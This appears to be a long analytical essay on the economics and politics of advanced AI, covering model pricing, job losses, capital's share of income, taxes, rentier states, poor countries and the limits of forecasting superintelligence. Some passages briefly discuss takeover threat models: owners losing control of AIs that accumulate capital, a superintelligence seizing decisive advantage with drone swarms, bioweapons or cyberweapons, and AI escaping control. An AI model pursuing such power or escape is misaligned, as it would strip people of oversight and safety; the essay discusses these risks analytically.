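Training a frontier model costs a great deal once, while serving one more customer costs little, so the largest seller can spread the training cost over the most customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several, but expected intense competition among less capable models. A small number of sellers does not prove that they can charge high prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study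 of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, notes that a firm may win a large market share because it is efficient, and that market power depends on the structure of the chain. For example, if many model developers relied on one chip maker, competition among the developers might eliminate their profits while the chip maker kept its own.

The market of 2026 looks much as Vipra and Korinek expected. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists that summer's price cuts. OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 26 June at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. It cut both prices by 80 per cent on 30 July and released a successor at 10 and 50 cents on 22 September. Over the same three months, the prices of its larger Sol model fell from $5 and $30 to $2 and $10. Anthropic released a cheaper version of its Opus model on the day OpenAI released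 the cheaper Sol.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to greater efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are probably right. Lower costs made the cuts affordable, and competition gave OpenAI a reason to pass the savings on. A monopolist passes on only half of any fall in its costs in the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

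Open-weight models limit prices because anyone with enough chips can sell access to them. In one week of October, Chinese models received about 48 per cent of developers' requests on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 per cent. DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million tokens read, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenRouter's users can easily switch suppliers, so these shares probably overstate how popular cheap models are in the whole market. Not every Chinese model is cheap, and Outlook Business' *China’s AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI* lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million tokens read, more than the $2 Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 5.

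Customers still pay much more for the best model. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost about three and a half times as much per test task as GPT-5.6 Sol but scored only 66 to Sol's 61. If some customers will pay that much for a five-point lead, a company with the only AGI could charge far more.

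### Jobs and wages

Competition between AI suppliers helps their customers but hurts the workers whom AI replaces. If a lone supplier charged $49 for an hour of bookkeeping, a human bookkeeper could still earn about that much. If competition pushed the price down to $5, nobody would pay a person much more than that for the same work. The bookkeeper would also pay less for other services, but perhaps not for housing and energy. Someone whose pay fell by half would be worse off unless the average price of what they buy also fell by half.

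In the past, most displaced workers eventually found other jobs. Customers who saved money on one product spent it on others, and new technology created new kinds of work, such as programming. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the job market, mostly in offices, shops and transport. About 60 per cent of the growing employment is in the best-paid two-fifths, and most of those jobs require a qualification. Even if total employment rose, many of the people who lost their jobs would struggle to find another.

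Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI will keep leaving new work for people. A calculator does arithmetic but a person has to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both. If AI could also learn each new job as quickly as people, new jobs would no longer protect wages.

If AI left people only a few tasks, their pay would depend on how much customers spent on those tasks. Suppose 100 workers earn $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. AI takes over nine-tenths of their tasks at almost no cost, and all 100 move to the remaining tenth, on which customers used to spend $500,000. If customers spend all the money this saves them on the remaining tasks, average pay stays at $50,000. If they spend it on land, energy and more AI instead, average pay falls to $5,000.

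### What the American job market shows so far

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the figures as about 31.9 million actual jobs against 33.4 million on that trend, a shortfall of 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

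Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that the main white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output has grown. Automation by AI would produce that pattern, but so would companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Higher interest rates may have contributed to the job losses. The number of jobs considered missing also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

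The timing also counts against AI as the main cause of the early decline. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* describes an analysis of unemployment records and 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues. They found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and levelled off after the launch. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk rose after the launch.

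Remote work may explain much of the trouble young graduates have had finding work. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared 2017–2019 with 2022–2024 and concluded that remote work accounted for nearly two-thirds of the rise in young graduates' unemployment, according to WQCS's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates* (2026). At one large technology company, software engineers who sat near their colleagues received about 20 per cent more feedback than those who did not. The company hired fewer graduates after it adopted remote work, and hired them again once it called staff back to the office. But the national data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

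Other evidence points more directly to AI. Total employment in the 18 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to affect fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8 per cent (Business Standard, *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*). Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are rising with the demand for healthcare, the fall was 1.6 per cent. Employers cut 4.8 per cent of customer service jobs, which consist largely of conversations that a chatbot can attempt. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* cites a finding that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs has fallen by 16 per cent since late 2022.

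AI has probably reduced hiring for some kinds of work, but nobody has shown how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs it accounts for. A stronger test would be whether, after coding agents spread in late 2025, hiring fell faster in the firms that used them most. The Burning Glass researchers found a small difference of this kind between industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries where AI use was widespread, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

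### When income moves from work to capital

American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and the owners of capital have received the rest. Most economists think this share has been stable because production needs both workers and machines. A carpenter gains little from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns them less and carpenters' time becomes more valuable.

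In late 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisited, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or taxes interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right once AI allows machines to run without workers.

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is

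(2/3) × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

where k is the amount of capital per worker compared with today, and 2/3 is the present ratio of 40 per cent to 60. The table shows labour's share of income as capital accumulates.

| Capital per worker (k) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 94% | 60% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% | 13% |

As capital accumulates, workers' share of income rises if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 1, and falls if it is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States, so the change they expect would be a break with the past. Pay can rise even as workers' share falls. With σ at 2 and 100 times as much capital, wages in this model would be 4.6 times today's level and output 21 times.

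Most people own too little capital to make up for lost wages. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own. For many others, the main asset is a house, which would play no part in making chips or robots. Ordinary savers also cannot easily buy shares in private companies, including many AI developers. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 per cent.

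Differences in saving would then widen the gap. If capital earned 20 per cent a year, a family that reinvested everything would multiply its fortune 237-fold in 30 years, while one that spent half of its returns would multiply its fortune only 17-fold. In an economy that needs workers, this accumulation pushes wages up and returns down, and people without capital can build wealth from their wages. With full automation, neither would happen.

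Several critics question parts of this argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share would fall to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. He lists how fast equipment wears out among the issues that people confuse in the debate. This wear matters because some of capital's income only replaces worn-out machines. If $100 worth of chips earned $40 a year but lost $30 in value, their owner would be only $10 better off. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz complains that economists on all sides of such debates often leave key assumptions unstated.

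A reader who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* also objected that the descendants of today's rich might not keep their wealth either. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would understand them better than any human investor. Capital might therefore pass to AIs, with the human share falling towards zero. This could happen only if the law let AIs own property or if owners lost control of their AIs in practice.

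### Taxes, pensions and public ownership

Most governments depend heavily on taxes on work. A country with a national income of $100 billion, of which $60 billion is wages, would collect $24 billion if it taxed wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. If wages fell to $20 billion and total income stayed the same, it would collect only $18 billion, while more people needed its help. If total income doubled and wages still made up a fifth of it, revenue would rise to $36 billion, but that would be 18 per cent of national income instead of 24. To keep collecting 24 per cent, the government would have to raise its tax on capital income from 15 to 22.5 per cent.

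State pensions are especially exposed where today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If the economy did not grow, a contribution of 20 per cent of wages would bring in $4 billion after the change, down from $12 billion before it. Private pension funds that hold shares would do much better. People who had already saved for retirement could become rich, while their children might have no wages to save. Trammell and Patel therefore expect inheritance to matter much more.

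They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with higher taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. Taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving, because people tend to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves. In a later note they concede that a tax on consumption could also reduce after-tax inequality, but they still prefer to redistribute capital itself because ownership brings power.

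Capital can move abroad much more easily than workers can. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. With returns of 5 per cent a year, the investor would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about eight years. With returns of 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think governments would have to agree on a common tax, and that fast growth would make agreement both more necessary and harder to reach. Land cannot move, but they estimate that income from all natural resources is only about 5 per cent of world income, so taxes on it could not replace taxes on work.

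The number of AI suppliers affects what a government can tax. If there were only one supplier, the government could tax its monopoly profit heavily and the company would still find it worthwhile to invest. If several suppliers competed, the gain would be spread across millions of customers as lower prices, and a tax on consumption would capture more of it than a tax on profits.

A windfall clause is an AI company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. A company gives up little by signing while such profits are unlikely. Suppose a company promised half of any yearly profit above 1 per cent of world output, which is $1.2 trillion today. If it earned $2 trillion, it would pay $400 billion, or about $50 for each person in the world. But if five companies each earned $400 billion, none would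 pay. A windfall clause therefore insures the public against a single company taking most of the profits, but only if that company is still willing or obliged to pay.

Governments could also buy or demand shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to citizens, as Alaska does with the returns on its oil savings. A stake in one developer might pay little if competition moved the profits to chip makers or power companies, so a fund that held shares across the economy would be safer. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel mention Bostrom's proposal to merge the leading AI projects into one or a few large companies that the public could invest in and the state would regulate like utilities. More people could then share in the profits, but the merger would also create the concentration of AI that a coup would require. Complete state ownership would solve the tax problem but leave citizens dependent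 on whoever ran the state.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, opposes relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to spend the revenue from AI on jobs in care, education and public services, because workers can demand better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful. His plan would work best while people were still better than AI at these jobs, or while the public still preferred people to do them. After that, the jobs would be a form of income support, and workers would gain little by threatening to quit.

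### Political power

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. Rich states depend on educated and productive citizens, who can remove leaders that neglect them because no leader can run an economy or an army alone. Companies that need skilled staff have to pay them well. Drago and Laine expect that if AI did the work, governments and companies would lose this reason to invest in people.

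Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about institutions in general. People obviously influence a state or an economy through voting and consumer choice, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human labour may matter even more. Governments built schools partly because industry needed educated workers, and extended political rights partly because armies needed willing soldiers. States have always needed people, so nobody has seen how a state would behave if it didn't.

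They identify three changes that would weaken citizens. The state would get more of its revenue from AI and less from people's wages. AI would take over policing and military work from people who might refuse an order, and would help the state stop protests before they grew. Laws that AIs wrote and interpreted might become too complicated for citizens to understand.

Both works compare the result to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government that does not need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and can use the resource income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Drago and Laine note that such states often do worse than others at raising ordinary people's living standards. But the effect is not automatic, since Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has stayed one while saving much of the income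 for the public. This suggests that citizens who secured their rights and a share of the income before AI replaced their work would be in a stronger position than those who waited.

The oil comparison may also understate the problem, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and oil has no aims of its own. In a LessWrong discussion of the idea, *I've held this view for years and am even more pessimistic*, one participant objected that AGI could be a powerful actor with no interest in taking direction from anyone. The reply was that the argument is about the incentives AGI would create for people in power, which could be harmful even if the AI were obedient.

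A single supplier would make a rentier state more likely, because the government could fund itself from one company's large profits and would have to please only that company. Several competing suppliers would make smaller profits, so the government would have to raise more of its money from the wider economy. But competition would not remove the danger. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to push companies and armies to hand decisions to AI.

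Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. As long as it lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work and because voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Democracies already support many people who do not work, including pensioners, who can vote. But a large working population has always paid for that support through taxes, and those workers expected to grow old themselves.

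They also suggest that people might keep some power after they are no longer needed for production, because many might still be able to cause harm. The reader from *Gradual Disempowerment* finds this unconvincing. Biological weapons, for instance, threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and a government that feared its citizens would have a reason to control them more tightly or to want fewer of them. Peaceful pressure through courts, votes and protests seems a safer basis for citizens' power, but it works only if those who control the machines respect it.

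*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The disruption might slow that progress. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, so companies that automated their customers' jobs could lose sales, and voters could restrict AI while they still had the means. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers part of this objection by arguing that growing companies would use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Much therefore depends on how long voters have before that happens. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome, and thinks that AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

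### Countries without frontier AI

Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to plentiful, badly used labour, which imported machines and methods quickly made much more productive. A country with a tenth of a rich country's income per person would catch up in about 80 years if it grew by 5 per cent a year and the rich country grew by 2 per cent.

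Full automation would remove the advantage that poor countries get from low wages. A clothing company has a reason to build a factory in Bangladesh if workers there earn a small fraction of American wages, but much less reason if robots do the sewing, because a robot costs about the same everywhere. The company might prefer to be near its customers, or wherever electricity is cheap. Trammell and Patel expect the relative incomes of countries to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person that each had when automation arrived, so a country that started with a tenth as much capital per person as another would continue to have about a tenth of the income per person.

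Countries that sell office work abroad could feel the effects before those that sell manufactured goods, because AI has so far advanced faster at cognitive tasks than at physical ones. The number of customer service staff in America is already falling, and call centres in India and the Philippines do much the same work. Garment workers might keep their advantage until robots are cheap and dexterous enough to replace them.

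Natural resources would help only some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil rather than its workers. Resources account for 5 per cent of world income, which is too little to support all the countries that now rely on cheap labour. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Poor countries would still gain as customers. A country with few doctors, teachers or engineers could rent AI to do their work, which might raise living standards more than a factory would. The gain would be larger with several suppliers and good open-weight models, because a clinic would then pay little more than the cost of running the model. A lone supplier could charge far more, and its government could cut the country off in a dispute. In either case, the country would lose the jobs that AI replaced, and most of the profits would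 arise abroad, where it could not tax them. It could tax purchases of AI, but that would raise the price for its clinics and schools.

Money would then have to come from the countries where the capital was. Trammell and Patel think sharing income between countries would become even more valuable than it is today, but they consider it even more utopian than a global capital tax. Rich countries now spend less than 1 per cent of their national income on foreign aid. A windfall clause could send money abroad without a treaty, but only if one company made an enormous profit and its government let the money leave.

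## Why the effects are hard to predict

People may be able to predict that a superintelligence will achieve its aims, but not how. To predict its effects on the economy and the balance of power, they would also have to know whose aims it served, whether rivals were catching up, and how governments and investors would react to the prediction. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress on some measures, and experts disagree even more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive.

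### Predicting a more capable mind

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence with the rise of humankind. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can adapt faster because they can test ideas in their heads. Vinge expected AI to be an equally large step, after which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers noticed the problem first, because they met "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine where current technology would lead.

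In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its goals.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no such person can exist.

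This argument rules out only predicting every decision a superintelligence makes, so people might still predict many of them. For example, a superintelligence aiming to answer correctly will say that two and two make four. The argument also assumes that the person predicting has no help. Engineers might predict a system's next action by running an identical copy on the same inputs, even if they are less clever than the system. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

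Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) argues that we can sometimes predict the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions without being able to predict the actions. A poor chess player cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next move against a weaker grandmaster, and would make the same guess for either player. But they can predict that Kasparov will probably win, because they know what he wants and how good he is at getting it. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can predict that a local friend will get to the airport without knowing which turns the friend will take.

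Such a prediction should be more confident when the gap in ability is larger. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent in a long match, but a 40-point lead gives an expected score of only about 56 per cent. The chess analogy therefore supports a confident forecast if one side has superintelligence and the other has nothing close to it, but it is much less useful if several developers have systems of similar ability, as they do today.

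Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the pieces. Chess also has a known aim. A superintelligence would be harder to predict because it might act anywhere and because nobody can yet reliably determine an AI's aims.

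The better people understand a field, the more they can rule out. In a discussion that Yampolskiy quotes, participants were confident that even an arbitrarily clever agent could not turn lead into gold by an ordinary chemical reaction. They expected more surprises from human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood. By this reasoning, a government can rule out some new explosives more confidently than it can rule out a new way of manipulating its officials.

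A country may therefore be right to expect defeat by a superintelligent attacker and still not know which weakness to repair.

### Sensitivity to small differences

Even someone who understood every AI system perfectly might be unable to predict how a race between two developers would end. When each advance speeds up the next, a small early difference can become a large one. Vinge compared this to an avalanche, which a small disturbance can set off. He hoped people could choose favourable starting conditions, but conceded they might not know which small changes would help.

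Suppose a lead of more than four months tends to grow, because the leader's AI improves faster than the follower can copy it, and a shorter lead tends to shrink. Suppose also that the difference between the lead and four months doubles every year.

| Lead at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 3 months | 2 months | None |
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
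| 4.5 months | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |

In one example, two leads that initially differ by one month diverge until one has shrunk to parity and the other has reached eight months and is still growing. Nobody can measure leads precisely enough to tell these cases apart, since estimates of China's lag range from under two months to almost a year. Halving the measurement error in this example would let a forecaster predict only one year further ahead.

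The numbers are invented, but Davidson's model of economic growth and RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage both contain such thresholds. The real world may or may not have one. If copying always halved a lead within a year, starting leads of 3.5 and 4.5 months would both shrink to about half a month after three years, and the initial difference would hardly matter.

A lead also changes slowly near the threshold. In the example, a lead of 4.1 months would grow to only 4.8 months in three years, so rivals would have time to notice and respond. Some effects, such as lower pay for human bookkeepers, do not depend on which company wins.

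### Models without a close precedent

Nothing in history closely resembles the arrival of AGI. The American nuclear monopoly, the Spanish conquests and Britain's industrial rise each resemble part of it, but none involved a technology that could do the work of its inventors. Economists therefore have to assume values for the quantities that matter most, such as how easily AI can replace people and how quickly ideas spread.

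Estimates of AI's economic effects vary enormously. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by a total of 1.5 per cent by 2035. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, or about 4 to 14 per cent over ten years. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled a world with AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year, a rate that would multiply it about fivefold in ten years.

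A single model can produce almost as wide a range. Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy in September 2026. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that annual GDP would reach $33.56 trillion by January 2030 without AI. It would be 1.6 per cent higher than that in the modest scenario, 8 per cent higher in the substantial one and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the American economy* (Horsley, 2026) describes an interactive version that lets people see the effects of their own assumptions. It can't show whether those assumptions are true.

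Karger and colleagues tried to separate the technology from its effects. They asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI could outdo people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Even then, the economists expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050, with 55 per cent of adults in the labour force, down from 62 per cent. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives growth of over 30 per cent a year when AI can do nearly all work.

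The economists relied partly on how earlier technologies had spread. Those technologies are a reasonable guide if important tasks still need people or if companies adopt AI slowly, but a poor one if workers can be manufactured. The economists seem to have recognised this, because their forecasts varied much more when they assumed rapid progress.

### Forecasts that change events

A forecast can also change the events it predicts. Pimpale notes that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that governments would race to build AGI. An official who expects a race may start one, though nobody has shown how much the essay influenced policy.

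Forecasts also affect investment. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* argues that predictions of extraordinary growth have increased spending on AI. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on what the world's knowledge workers earn. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company then raised $81 billion in November 2026, and quotes a journalist as saying the money will buy computing power for AI that improves itself. Optimistic forecasts may therefore help to fund the progress they predict, although investors also consider sales.

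A warning that one developer will dominate can make that outcome less likely if it leads developers to slow down or rivals to prepare. Suppose that a leader would have a 60 per cent chance of dominance if nobody expected it, and that for every 10 percentage points in a published forecast, people took precautions that cut the real chance by 5 points. A forecast of 60 per cent would reduce the chance to 30 per cent. But a forecast of 40 per cent would reduce it to 40 per cent, so the forecast would still be right after people had reacted.

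Forecasters who understand how people will react can therefore sometimes allow for it. But more than one forecast may prove right. For example, a project might have an 80 per cent chance of success if investors fund it and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. If investors fund only projects that they think will probably succeed, a forecast of either 80 or 20 per cent would be accurate, because the first would attract funding and the second would deter it.

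### How well forecasters have done

Early forecasts about AI were too optimistic. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

Several recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for predictions of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate predictions, predicted 3.5. Before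 the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Within three weeks, AI had made most of the progress that the experts expected to take eight months.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI helped to prove one of these famous mathematical problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, the forecast would have implied only about a 6 per cent chance in any one year, though one early success does not prove the forecast wrong.

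Forecasts have erred in both directions. For example, measurable progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. Forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks a group who publish their dates for AGI. FutureSearch, which hosts the same analysis, counts AI as AGI once it can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024 the forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. These reversals suggest that even close observers give a lot of weight to the latest models.

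Forecasts of AI's economic effects have almost no track record. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. American unemployment was 4.2 per cent in October 2026, but his five-year period doesn't end until 2030. Researchers also disagree about the effects AI has already had. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study which found that young workers' employment had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, as it has in the United States. But the study also found that the fall was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI.

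### What experts, staff and the public expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for AGI than many people in the industry do. The institute asked its panellists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions.

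- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by people's performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the median year, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80 per cent and gave 2047 as the median year.

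People often quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that date does not account for the 20 per cent chance that the panel will not agree before 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the chance would not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people. The definition is also demanding, because one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years after AI had transformed most of the others.

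Predicting what a panel will agree on is different from predicting the technology, and the two are easy to confuse. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on its LEAP panel because of an error over a question that asked what a panel would agree on, according to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. Among the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. The question was about ability, so those who said yes did not necessarily expect AI to have made such a discovery by then.

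NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports August surveys of 10,980 adults, weighted to represent the country, and 1,334 Anthropic staff. When the polling firm surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure had risen to 44 per cent. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75 per cent of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28 per cent of theirs.

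Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public.

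Anthropic's staff see new models early, which may make them better informed. But the company's value depends on high expectations, and its staff probably believed in rapid progress before they joined. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of the year, so perhaps only a quarter responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

The researchers also put people's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth those answers implied for 2030. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) gives median growth of 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for staff, and attributes most of the difference to beliefs about how much time AI saves. But because everyone's answers went through the same model, these figures leave out any disagreement about how AI affects growth.

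When Karger and colleagues asked people directly, the median respondent in every group they surveyed, including the public and employees of AI companies, expected growth of just 2.5 per cent. They also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive.

Expectations about unemployment also differ. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, most Anthropic staff expect American unemployment to exceed 12 per cent in 2030, while most American workers expect it to be about 8 per cent or less. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

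### What people can still predict

Some processes are predictable in outline even though nobody can predict each step. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found simple rules for the large-scale behaviour of some systems whose details could be worked out only by running them.

Physical laws rule out some futures, such as those with weapons that travel faster than light or factories that run without energy. But they would still allow a wide range of outcomes, including an economy many times larger than today's and weapons that nobody has designed.

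Prices and incentives allow narrower predictions. Competition, for instance, will probably push the price of AI towards its running cost, whatever method the AI uses. In reply to Vinge, Nick Bostrom said he expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. The winner of that competition would still be uncertain. For a world under a single power, Bostrom suggested asking what the people who built the first superintelligence would value, because the world would probably come to match those values.

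Pimpale offers two rules for guessing which weapons might give a decisive advantage. The first weapons a superintelligence develops will probably be ones people already expect within 20 to 50 years, because those are the easiest to reach. And a power that wants to dominate will probably use the first adequate weapon it has, since waiting would give rivals time to catch up. Pimpale's list includes drone swarms, biological weapons and cyberweapons.

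Pimpale gives the example of the novelist H. G. Wells, whose 1914 book *The World Set Free* described atomic bombs about 30 years before anyone built one. Wells knew from the physics of his day that radium held a huge amount of energy, and he reasoned that releasing it quickly would make a terrible weapon, though he did not know how to do it.

The Wells example is weak evidence for a general rule, because people forget the writers whose imagined weapons never worked. A general in 1914 also could not have learned from the novel which country would build the bomb first. The rule is still useful for deciding what to defend against, but it would soon stop being useful in an intelligence explosion. If weapons research went 100 times faster, it would cover 20 to 50 years of progress in about two and a half to six months, and would then move on to weapons that nobody had imagined.

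### Caution, speed or keeping options open

Unpredictability is a reason for caution when a mistake would be permanent, as it would be if an AI escaped control or a dictator took over the world. Yampolskiy concludes that developers can make AI safer but never completely safe. If they cannot predict what a system will do, they need time to watch it on small tasks before they trust it with large ones.

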